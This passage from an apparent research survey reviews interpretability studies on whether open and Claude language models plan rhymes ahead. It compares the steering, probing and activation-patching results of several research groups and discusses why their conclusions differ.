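The idea was also tested outside poetry, where the models had no reason to plan a rhyme. The test used short fragments from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and boosted the features to three, five or seven times their original strength. In one fragment, a girl named Mia goes for a walk and sees a cat. Without steering, the model wrote that she started to follow it. With the "night" feature boosted, it wrote that she "saw a cat in the night". Boosting a "dream" feature often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

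In these examples the model adds words that suit the target, which is backward planning over a word or two. But the results were sensitive to steering strength, and steering too strongly made the model repeat the target or insert it where it didn't fit. A steered text counted as a full success only if it contained the target, stayed coherent up to that point and adapted the preceding words. Even the 14B model's texts met all three criteria in only about 10% of cases. The researchers judged the adaptation by hand and are unsure how the features work. One possibility is that the model has learned common phrases ending in "night" and the feature makes all of them more likely.

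The same study included a test on stories that shows how a probe can mislead. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. From the hidden state at the end of the prompt, a probe could predict which of four common animals the model would choose. It did best on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. (F1 combines the rate of missed cases with the rate of false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

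The researchers then replaced that hidden state, at every layer, with the one from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change. The state the probe read therefore did not decide the animal, though information about the animal could have survived at earlier positions, which the patch didn't alter. The sentences also gave little sign of preparation, since a phrase like "a small, curious" could introduce a fox or almost anything else.

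Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the usual training method does little to encourage planning, because the model predicts each token from the correct text so far. Even if it would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Training on text that the model generates itself, as in some forms of post-training, might encourage planning more. Their experiments didn't test this.

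### A stricter test on the carrot couplet

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, applied a formal test of planning to the couplet about the carrot. Their model was the small Gemma-2-2B, and their features came from sparse autoencoders. They call a feature a planning feature if it meets two conditions:

1. **Future-token encoding.** The feature points to a word that the model will write later. To check, the researchers convert the feature's direction into scores for every token in the vocabulary and see whether the later word is near the top.
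2. **Precursor influence.** Subtracting the feature's direction at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between there and the later word, and removes the later word from the text.

If a feature points to a later word but affects it only at the position just before that word, the case counts as improvisation. The test is inconclusive when the later word already appears in the prompt or when steering produces nonsense. The second condition for planning covers both forward and backward planning, because the words leading up to the later word must also change, as they did in Haiku.

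Testing every feature at every layer and position would take about 42 million trials for a 100-token prompt, so the researchers kept only the features needed to recover at least 60% of the model's prediction for the next token. They then grouped the features that pointed to the same later word and steered the features in each group together.

The instruction-tuned version of Gemma, which was trained further on example answers, completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both conditions at any point in the line. When the researchers inspected the circuit for "habit" by hand, they found one group of features that responded to sounds such as "et" and another that responded to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step, and suppressing them left the earlier words unchanged.

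On this reading, Gemma combined sound and meaning at the end of the line, as the improvisation hypothesis predicts. "Habit" was also one of the two candidates active at Haiku's newline, so two models may reach the same word in different ways. But this evidence comes from a single prompt, and the criteria can detect a plan only if some feature points clearly to the planned word.

Nainani and colleagues also compared Gemma before and after instruction tuning, but on short programming tasks rather than rhyme. Their method classified 24 of the 60 tasks they analysed, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the tuned model had to sort pairs by their second element. It wrote a comma partly because it would need the number 1 later in the line. When they suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead.

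The untuned model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It still had planning features, but some pointed to the wrong token. For one formula, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the right answer. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose better among plans it could already form. It is unknown whether the same holds for rhyme.

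Some of the planning labels look doubtful. In the formula task, the method traced the plan for "2" back to the first layer at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. A hidden state that early in the network contains little beyond the word itself and some nearby context, so it is an odd place to find a plan for a formula. The researchers acknowledge that some features met both conditions even though only one of each feature's top ten tokens was related to the task.

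### Looking for Haiku's planning site in small models

The most extensive attempt to reproduce the Haiku result comes from Jacopin, in September 2026. He worked on one consumer graphics card with four base models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two sizes of Qwen3. He paired them with open cross-layer transcoders and split Anthropic's finding into three claims:

- Steering affects the rhyme at only one position in the text.
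- That position is the newline before the line, several words ahead of the rhyme.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim could be true even of a model that improvises, since steering just before the rhyme would probably work in any model. Only the other two claims would show that the model selected the word early.

Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these transcoders, so he searched for features by their outputs. He compared the direction each feature writes with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, kept the features that matched clean English words, and sorted them by rhyme. This method finds features that promote a word, but it can miss features that represent a planned word in some other form. Jacopin treats this as the main limit on his results.

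His prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word, because the models rarely rhymed without earlier lines to imitate. In the main Gemma example, the third line ended in "about". He suppressed features for that rhyme and injected a feature for "around", testing this separately at each position in the poem. At the last position, the probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.48. At every other position, including all three newlines, it barely changed.

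A wider set of 444 pairs, each combining a poem with an injected word, gave the same result. The injection had a detectable effect in 247 pairs, and in all 247 the effect peaked at the last token of the prompt. The first claim therefore holds in these models, but at a different position than in Haiku, where it holds at the newline.

The location of the largest effect is probably weak evidence of where the models choose a rhyme. The models predict the next word directly from the last position, so anything that promotes a word there has a short path to the output. When Jacopin injected random features, most of them also had their largest effect at the last position, though a far smaller one. The features he suppressed were not active there, so suppressing them removed nothing the model was using. In Haiku, by contrast, the suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" features had been active.

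For the third claim, Jacopin examined every active feature at the newlines and counted those that pointed to the coming rhyme. Such features were no more common there than in the middle of a line. In Gemma, for example, the rate was 0% at the newlines and 0.28% mid-line. Results may differ in larger models. Maar and colleagues found a feature for "-ight" words in Gemma 2 9B that was also active on the newline after a couplet's first line, but not after its second. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B did not show this pattern.

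### Steering while the model writes a whole line

These prompts stopped one word before the rhyme, so the model had no line left to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the newline after the third line, steered the models at that newline, and let them write the fourth line. He collected 8,640 lines across four combinations of model and transcoder. These included lines written without steering and lines where he only suppressed or only injected features.

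The table compares unsteered lines with lines where he did both. The two Gemma rows use different transcoders for the same model.

| Model | Injected word | Lines in each condition | Lines opening with the injected word, unsteered → steered | Lines ending in its rhyme family, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | around | 720 | 0 → 703 | 21 → 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | can | 720 | 0 → 366 | 0 → 0 |
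| Llama 3.2 1B | that | 540 | 1 → 470 | 0 → 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | myself | 180 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 |

In the first row, steering put "around" at the start of 703 of the 720 lines but hardly changed the rhymes at the end. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

The rise from 21 to 38 is misleading because a line that starts and ends with "around" counts as a success. Among lines that didn't contain "around", the number ending in a word that rhymes with it fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin chose this recount after seeing the data, but his original measure gave no clear evidence that the rhyme had changed either.

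He estimates that the experiment would have detected a shift even if it occurred in only about 1% to 6% of lines, depending on the model. That rules out a success rate near the 70% seen in Haiku, at least for these features. The Qwen test is much weaker than the others because steering Qwen seldom changed even the first word.

### Replacing the newline state

Jacopin might still have steered with the wrong features. Activation patching avoids this problem because it copies a state that the model produced. He wrote pairs of poems that were identical until the last word of the third line, which had a different rhyme sound in each. He then copied the newline state from one poem into the other at every layer and had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line.

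If the newline state determined the rhyme, copying that state from another poem should have made the new line rhyme with that poem. This happened in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. The two newline states were measurably different, so the newline carried information about the preceding word, but copying that information didn't change the rhyme.

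The patch left the last word of the third line in place. If Gemma gets the rhyme sound from that word, as the larger Qwen models seem to, patching the newline probably wouldn't change much. The result is therefore evidence against a plan at the newline that controls the rhyme, but it doesn't rule out an earlier source for the sound, such as the word itself.

Without patching, Gemma rhymed with the third line in only 357 of 1,260 cases (28%) on these poems, so even a perfect transfer would probably have changed the rhyme in only about that share of lines. The observed rate was still far lower, at under 1%. Llama rhymed too rarely for Jacopin to include it, so the patching result covers only Gemma.

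### What the null result allows

Jacopin considers three explanations. Planning may appear only in larger models, which would fit the trend that Hanna and Ameisen found. The small models may plan in a form that his features could not capture. Or they may choose the rhyme only when they reach it. He thinks the patching test removes the main support for the second explanation, because the test didn't depend on features.

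The third reading is the simplest, and Jacopin presented it as a finding in an earlier version of the paper. The reviewers persuaded him that failing to find a plan doesn't prove improvisation, so he now describes the result as a boundary condition, meaning that Anthropic's finding does not extend to these models with these tools. His experiments can't show whether model size is the reason. It may be relevant that *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that patching at the line break redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, which is about ten times as large as his largest model.

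Using different transcoders with the same procedure also changed the largest relative steering effect by more than a millionfold. In one small Qwen model, replacing a single injected feature with another raised the effect from 3.5 times the original probability to 33,860 times. Even then, the new word had a probability of only 0.009, too low to affect much of what the model wrote, so reporting only the ratio would greatly exaggerate the effect.

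For the same reason, comparisons between models of different sizes need care when each model has its own transcoder. In Jacopin's tests, the 0.6B Qwen model responded more strongly than the 1.7B model, although larger models generally responded more strongly. Both effects were tiny, and the quality of the transcoders may explain the difference.

### The earlier claim of early commitment

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026), Jacopin had argued more boldly that small models do commit to a rhyme early. He called this pattern prolepsis, from a Greek word for anticipation. On this account, a model settles on an answer in its early layers, attention heads carry the answer forward, and no later layer corrects it. "Early" refers to layers of the network, not words of the poem, so a model could commit in this sense at the very token where it writes the rhyme.

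The April paper presented its results as a replication of the Haiku finding because steering worked at a single position, the last token of the prompt. In July, Jacopin added a note to the paper saying that the newline has no effect in these models. The September controls weaken the replication further, since even random features tend to have their greatest effect at the last position.

He had also claimed that only cross-layer transcoders could reveal the planning circuit, after six other methods failed to redirect the rhyme. The revised paper limits this claim to the six methods he tried. The comparison was also uneven, because he judged those methods by whether the target became the model's top prediction but judged the transcoder by how much the target's probability rose. The transcoder tests also suppressed the old rhyme while injecting the new one, whereas the other tests only injected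 the new one.

Before any steering, the rhyme features had exactly zero activation at the last token. A further analysis had initially found them active there because of a coding error in Jacopin's program, which fed the transcoder hidden states from the wrong point in each layer. The steering results did not depend on that analysis.

Jacopin's claim that one attention head in Gemma carries the rhyme decision is harder to settle. Under steering, the head's attention to the position he called the planning site fell from 0.32 to 0.27, but this measurement came from a single poem. The steering features were also inactive in Gemma at every position he later checked, so the head may have been responding to the added vector rather than to the model's own rhyme decision.

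The April paper also proposed that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme. Gemma, with 26 layers, rhymed more reliably than Llama, with 16. But the two models also differ in training data and design, and Jacopin now calls the depth threshold a hypothesis. His supporting test skipped some of Gemma's layers and used only ten couplets. Gemma produced two rhymes with all its layers, none without the last four, and eight without the last two.

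The later findings have little effect on the factual recall experiment. Jacopin used 89 pairs of factual prompts and replaced Llama's hidden states at the subject of the sentence with those for a different subject. Replacing them in the first four layers changed the model's answer in 22.5% of trials, and replacing them in the last four never did. He interprets this as a decision that later layers can't reverse. A simpler possibility is that attention had already copied the information to other positions by then, so changing the original had no effect.

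## Steering and patching the rhyme without transcoders

Maar and colleagues don't need suitable features because they compute steering vectors directly from a model's hidden states. In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui mostly copy hidden states from one prompt to another, which takes even less preparation. Both methods are cheap enough to try on many models. Maar's project page on Manifund, a fundraising site for researchers, lists the computing bill for the steering study as roughly $600 to $800.

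### A steering vector made from first lines

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They included base and instruction-tuned versions of nearly every model. For each of ten rhyme families, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines of couplets. The researchers used 85 of these to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. They rewrote some training sets in which too many lines ended in the same word, because balanced sets gave better vectors.

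The vector that changes one rhyme family into another is

steering vector = 1.5 × (mean hidden state for the new family − mean hidden state for the old family)

Both means come from the same layer and the same position, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. The researchers add the vector at that token only and let the model write the second line.

For example, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steering it towards "-ight" uses the average hidden state for lines that end in "-ight" and the average for lines that end in "-ing". Suppose one of the thousands of numbers in the hidden state averages 2.0 in the first set and 0.8 in the second. The difference is 1.2, and steering adds 1.5 times that, or 1.8, to the number. Numbers unrelated to the rhyme should have similar averages in both sets,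 so steering should barely change them. With the vector added, Gemma wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The line changed from the third word on.

A multiplier of 1 would move an average "-ing" state exactly onto the average "-ight" state. Maar and colleagues report that this often works but that 1.5 or 2 gives more consistent results, perhaps because a larger multiplier makes up for errors in the estimated vector.

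The researchers tested steering on 20 pairs of rhyme families and sampled 1,000 couplets for each pair. For each model, they used the layer and position where steering worked best, so the results show how far each model can be steered under favourable conditions. For the most capable models, a few training lines, or even a single pair, were enough to produce a working steering vector.

### Does the line lead up to its rhyme?

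Even if steering changes the last word, the model may have written the rest of the line without regard to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore devised a regeneration test for backward planning. One of their couplets begins with a house built of brick and continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They remove the first line and the word "trick", then ask the model to complete "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model still picks "-ick" words unusually often with no first line to rhyme with, the remaining words must make that ending more likely.

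To estimate the chance rate, the researchers averaged how often the new word fell into each of the other rhyme families. Every model restored the original family more often than that average.

They then applied the test to steered lines. A line such as "Soaring above bathed in a golden" should lead to "light" even without the first line or the steering vector. In most models, steered lines were completed with a word from the new rhyme family about as often as ordinary lines were completed with a word from their own. Steering had therefore changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

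Subject matter may explain part of this result. Many "-ight" words are about light and darkness, so a first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about stars. "Light" would then be a likely last word even if the model had not planned a rhyme. Steered lines are a better test because they follow a first line from a different rhyme family. But the steering vector could also encode subject matter if the "-ight" training lines mention darkness more often than the others.

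The test can also succeed when only a word or two prepares for the rhyme, as "golden" does for "light". Success therefore supports backward planning over a short distance, but it doesn't show that a model composes the whole line around its ending. Hanna and Ameisen found little preparation of this kind in Qwen couplets.

To see where steering takes effect, Maar and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with and without the vector at each token of the second line. In larger and instruction-tuned models, steering changed the most likely next token at more positions. The position of the first change depended much less on model size. Larger models may therefore prepare for the rhyme more strongly without starting much earlier.

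### Model size, instruction tuning and position

Larger models generally rhymed more often than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more often than their base versions. Model family also mattered, as the tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly more often than the tuned Qwen3 8B, which is eight times its size.

In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. The steered rate was much lower only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering. The measures of backward planning also tended to be higher in larger and instruction-tuned models.

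Maar and colleagues suggest that post-training may strengthen planning. A simpler possibility is that tuned models are more likely to treat the heading "A rhyming couplet:" as a request for a rhyme. All the planning measures rose with the rate of rhyming, and the links between them weakened when the researchers kept only cases where the model rhymed reliably. The experiments don't separate better planning from a stronger tendency to rhyme.

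The researchers ruled out the possibility that steering simply substitutes a final token shared by all the words in a rhyme group, such as "-ight" words, without involving sound. Between 51% and 72% of the rhyme words, depending on the model family, were single tokens, and restricting the tests to first lines that ended in such words made little difference.

The position of the intervention mattered more. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the earlier layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and even in those models it was slightly less effective than steering at the last word. Maar and colleagues suspect this is because later positions still receive some information about the original rhyme directly from that word, which steering at the newline doesn't change.

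They conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models as small as 1B parameters. Steering at the last word is weak evidence for this because it would also work in a model that improvises, as would the steering of Qwen's rhyme features. For most of the 23 models, the case for planning therefore depends on the regeneration test.

Maar and colleagues also tried to steer models toward a particular word. They computed newline vectors for "light" and "night", using only first lines after which the model chose the intended word at least 80% of the time. They then steered the line that follows "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so the vector had to change the word without changing the rhyme. It shifted the probability of a word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families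 did. The vectors may have been imprecise because only a handful of first lines met the 80% threshold, but the result also fits the researchers' suggestion that only larger models plan for specific words.

### Steering an answer and the word before it

The same method worked on short questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering at the end of the question made all 23 models more likely to give the other noun. It also shifted their choice between "a" and "an", which suggests backward planning over one word, with the article chosen to fit the noun that follows.

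The vector might have changed only the article, after which the model picked a noun to fit. Maar and colleagues tested this possibility with a counting problem in which 4 of 7 keys were lost and the model had to continue "Now there". Gemma 3 27B normally answers "are 3". Steering towards "1" made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". So in this example the vector affected the number directly, as well as the verb. Steering worked unusually well here. Across the test questions, it changed the number in no more than 9% of answers.

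### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

Maar and colleagues steered the tuned Gemma 2 9B at the newline token in layer 27 to find out how that token affects later words. They found two attention heads that read the added vector, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31. They then ran the model without steering, replacing only these two heads' outputs with those from the steered run.

Without steering, Gemma prefers to finish the brick couplet with "every trick", but when steered towards "-ain", it prefers "sun and rain". To measure this preference, the researchers compared Gemma's scores for the first token of each ending, before conversion to probabilities. The score for "sun" minus the score for "every" was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads replaced.

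share recovered = (4.61 + 2.6) ÷ (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

In the other three couplets, the two heads recovered 59%, 66% and 93% of the effect. In the 66% case, Gemma still scored its original ending higher, so recovering most of the score difference did not always change what it would write.

Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the newline. They contribute substantially to Gemma's predictions only at certain positions, usually near the end of the line. Feed-forward networks in layers 30 to 39 then turn the information into predictions of specific words.

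These heads can also affect words before the rhyme word. In the brick couplet, they help Gemma produce "sun" two words before "rain". The evidence comes from four examples, at points where steering had a large effect, so it shows how a rhyme can influence earlier words but not how often it does. The question-answering task relied on different heads.

### What a multiplier of 1.5 means

Using one multiplier for every model makes the steering results harder to compare. Jacopin repeated the procedure on three of the 23 models and found that the vectors, before multiplication, had lengths of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The same multiplier adds a vector 29 times as long in Gemma as in Llama 3.2 1B.

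The effects also differed in direction. Steering lowered the rhyme rate from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B at a multiplier of 1. Matching the length of the added vector did not remove this difference. However, Jacopin steered at a fixed depth, about 80% of the way through each network, whereas Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer and position, so his results are more a reason for caution when comparing models than a failed replication.

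Vector length is also an incomplete measure, because some models have much larger hidden states than others. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) proposes a relative one:

relative strength = multiplier × length of steering vector ÷ typical length of hidden state

With a multiplier of 1.5, a vector of length 4 added to a state of length 20 has a relative strength of 0.3, as does a vector of length 116 added to a state of length 580. The gap between Llama and Gemma could therefore be smaller in relative strength than in raw vector length.

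Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* that the problem can distort conclusions about model size. They steered Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris, using differences between mean hidden states. The unscaled vector was 0.12 to 0.27 times as long as the hidden state, depending on the model, with no steady relation to model size. When they used the same multiplier and layer for every model, larger models appeared easier to steer. That trend disappeared when they corrected the units, chose the layer and strength on separate data, or used a better measure of success.

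Still, keeping the vector's original length helps avoid making too large a change. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes steering a model that judges hazards in images. In the layers it used, hidden states had average lengths of 244 to 391, while the differences between means had lengths of 33 to 59. Adding a vector as long as the hidden state would have made a change about seven times as large as those differences, and the model would probably have produced nonsense.

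On the rhyme task, a multiplier of 1.5 steers each model by one and a half times the typical difference between its own rhyme families. This is a sensible way to test whether a model responds to steering, but a poor way to rank models by how strongly they respond. Larger models also rhymed more often without steering, which is further evidence linking size to planning.

### Reading the rhyme at the newline

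Ma and Rui studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first used probes to find where information about the second line's rhyme word was available.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets on varied subjects. The researchers removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They trained probes on the models' hidden states for 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the new line, and tested them on the other 200. They used separate probes for the last word of the first line, the newline and positions in the second line.

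Similar probes on 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, served as a control. Their accuracy fell steadily as the target moved further ahead. At eight tokens, they did no better than a baseline that used only overall word frequencies. Probes predicted the rhyme word in a couplet much more accurately, even though it also came about eight tokens after the newline on average.

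This shows that hidden states don't always reveal words eight tokens ahead. But the probes may be detecting only the sound of the first line's ending. A predictor given only the last word of the first line would be a closer comparison.

Probes at the newline also did better than probes at the first token of the second line, and this advantage tended to grow with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B, on a scale where 1 would mean that the newline probe was always right and the other always wrong. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the advantage was clearly different from zero in the largest model of each family, but not in models up to 8B.

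Something about the newline seems to concentrate information about the rhyme there. If later positions simply accumulated information, probes at those positions should have done at least as well. Ma and Rui point out that the newline may still only attend to the rhyme word and copy its sound, without any later computation using the copy.

### Swapping "fright" for "fear"

Patching tests whether the models use that information, and it needs no multiplier. Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in their last word. In one pair, one first line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the other ended in "fear" instead. Swapping such close synonyms changes the rhyme but barely changes the meaning. Each prompt also included the first few words of the second line, in this case "and hoped that".

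The researchers copied the hidden state at the last word or the newline from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt, one layer at a time. They then counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". In a successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". Each result is based on 100 lines, 20 from each of the five pairs.

In Gemma-3-27B, copying the state at the last word worked well in the early layers but much less well from about layer 30. At about the same depth, copying the newline state began to work, and its success rate peaked at 63% in layer 33 (95% interval 48% to 78%). The rate for individual pairs varied from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui call this change a handoff because the position that controls the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline.

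The handoff did not appear in any other model tested. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying the state at the last word worked at every layer, while copying the newline state had almost no effect, even though it contains readable information about the rhyme. These models seem to take the rhyme for the second line directly from the last word.

The researchers also copied the state at all layers at once. The table gives the percentage of lines that took the new rhyme for some of the 14 models.

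| Model | State copied at the last word | State copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Both interventions can work in Gemma-3-27B because the newline comes after the word. If the researchers change the word at every layer, the newline copies the changed sound. If they change only the newline, the word still carries the original sound, which may explain the lower success rate.

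Neither size nor strong rhyming alone explains the handoff. The 70B Llama model showed none, and neither did Gemma-3-12B, although it took up the new rhyme in 90% of lines when the researchers changed the word. Gemma-3-27B may not be the only model with a handoff, because Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B, the other model that Maar and colleagues could steer at the newline. When Jacopin patched the newline in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, the rhyme did not change.

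Two controls on the last-word intervention showed that disruption alone doesn't produce the new rhyme. Replacing the state with zeros, or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, gave success rates near zero. On the "fright" and "fear" pair, the actual patch succeeded 96% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and 90% of the time in Qwen3-32B.

Ma and Rui also repeated the comparison with mean-difference steering at a multiplier of 1.5. Steering at the newline in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B succeeded for 85% to 95% of lines, but it had no clear effect in the largest Qwen and Llama models. Patching gave the same pattern, so the difference between models probably doesn't come from the choice of multiplier. Both experiments measured whether the new line rhymed with the other prompt, not whether it ended in a particular word. The newline in Gemma-3-27B might therefore hold only a rhyme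 sound, without the specific candidate words that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.

### Five heads carry the sound to the newline

Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads that bring the rhyme to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the newline attended to the last word. In three of them, at least 95% of the newline's attention went to that word.

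Replacing the outputs of the top three heads together still had almost no effect. Replacing those of the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, switched 46% of lines to the new rhyme. That is about three-quarters of the 63% achieved by replacing the whole newline state at the best layer.

The heads could have been carrying other differences between the two prompts, so the researchers also used path patching, which isolates one route through the network. It has two steps:

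1. Run the "fright" prompt, replacing only the state at "fright" with the one from "fear", and record what the five heads write to the newline.
2. Run the original "fright" prompt again and insert only those recorded outputs at the newline.

Any change in the rhyme must then have travelled from the word through the five heads to the newline. This intervention changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, which is 90% of the full effect. Random sets of heads and a set chosen for attention to the comma had no effect. Changing the feed-forward outputs at the newline also had no effect, which suggests that attention carries the rhyme there. Adding more heads didn't help, and with 15 heads the success rate fell to 32%. The 90% figure is uncertain because it comes from only five prompt pairs, and the model might use different heads for other rhyme families.

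The five heads bring the rhyme sound to the newline before the second line begins, whereas the two heads that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B carry it from the end of the first line to the words of the second.

Ma and Rui acknowledge that Gemma-3-27B might use the newline only when researchers insert a different rhyme there. An earlier experiment by Maar and colleagues on the same model partly addresses this, because it removed information instead of inserting it. They blocked attention to the last word of the first line, to the newline, or to both. Gemma still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well when only one was blocked, but could no longer rhyme well when both were. Its regeneration score was highest when it could attend to both. Gemma therefore seems to use the newline in ordinary writing, with the word itself as a second source for the rhyme.

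## Why the rhyme studies disagree

Researchers have looked for rhyme planning in open models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters and in two Claude models of undisclosed size, and have reached different conclusions.

| Study | Models | Position that controls the rhyme | Forward planning | Backward planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Newline | Yes, for specific words | Yes, in a few examples |
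| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Newline (the only position steered) | Partly, as steering worked about half the time | Not tested |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Last word of the first line (the only position where they injected a new rhyme) | Yes in 8B and 14B, for the rhyme sound | Little |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Last position before the rhyme | No | No |
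| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | Last position before the rhyme | None found | None found |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, 1B to 32B | Last word of the first line, and also the newline in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Yes, in all | Yes, in all |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, 0.6B to 70B | Last word of the first line, with a handoff to the newline in Gemma 3 27B | Yes, but weak or absent in the smallest Qwen3 models | Not tested |

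### Differences between the models

Model size explains part of this pattern. The two studies that found no planning tested only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen's results improve with model size. Small models also rhyme badly, which makes a failed intervention hard to interpret.

Model size doesn't explain which position controls the rhyme. Changing the activations at the newline redirects the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 70B. There is also no single size at which all models start or stop relying on the last word before the newline. When Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at that word, 59% of lines from the 1B Llama model took the new rhyme, compared with 15% from the larger Qwen3-1.7B.

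Model family matters too, since the only open models known to use the newline are Gemma models. Tokenization may be one reason. The Qwen3 and Llama 3 tokenizers encode a comma and the line break after it as one token, while Gemma 3's encodes them as two. A separate newline token might make it easier to store a rhyme there. However, the smaller Gemma 3 models also have a separate newline token and don't use it this way, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation.

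Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time. A model has limited capacity, so it first learns the kinds of planning that most reduce its training error. In training, it has to choose between "a" and "an" constantly but rarely sees couplets. If this is right, two models of the same size could differ because one saw more verse in training, but nobody has tested this on the models in the table.

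### Differences between the tools

Anthropic's transcoders have 10 to 2,000 times as many features as the open ones Jacopin used. A smaller transcoder has fewer features available for individual words, which may be why Anthropic found a "rabbit" feature where Hanna and Ameisen mostly found features for sounds. But transcoder quality can't explain why the newline has no effect in so many models, because patching, which doesn't use a transcoder, gave the same result in Gemma 2 2B and in Qwen3 and Llama models of up to 70B.

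How researchers searched for features probably matters more. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from "rabbit", whereas Jacopin searched for features that promote rhyme words, which favours features that act just before the word appears. He warns that the two searches can lead to opposite conclusions even when the intervention is the same. In one of his comparisons, the features of a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B seemed to have no effect on the rhyme, but after he corrected the rule for ranking them, they raised the probability of the target word by about 0.9.

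Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features had a different weakness. Most of the features it picked out were relevant, but it missed many other relevant ones. The missed features would have kept representing the old rhyme while the researchers injected the new one, which could have made both the new rhyme and any preparation for it look weaker than they were.

Steering strength also affects success rates. The best strength in Jacopin's tests ranged from 1 to 25, depending on the model, transcoder and rhyme, so a single setting would have understated the effect in most cases. But none of the eight strengths he tried changed the rhyme when applied at the newline. Patching, which has no strength to set, showed the same contrast between models, so the difference in position seems to be real.

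### Two tests of backward planning

The studies disagree about backward planning even within the Qwen3 family, so model family alone can't explain the disagreement. Maar and colleagues found that every Qwen3 model they tested wrote lines that led up to their rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen used a different test and found little sign of this in Qwen3 models of up to 14B parameters.

Maar and colleagues remove the first line and have the model fill in the last word again, so even a slight effect of the remaining words on its choice should be visible over many samples. Hanna and Ameisen compare the steered wording with the original while still steering towards the new rhyme. The wording makes no difference in couplets where steering is strong enough to determine the last word by itself, and slightly helpful wording may not be enough to produce the new rhyme where steering fails.

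A model that prepares for its rhyme only weakly, or only in the last two or three words, could pass the refilling test and fail the comparison. Hanna and Ameisen's evidence of short set phrases such as "in the night" fits this description. The refilling test is therefore more sensitive, but a model can also pass it because of a line's subject matter.

The two sets of results may therefore be compatible. Applying both tests to the same lines would settle much of the question. Removing the last three or four words instead of one would also show how early the model starts preparing the rhyme.

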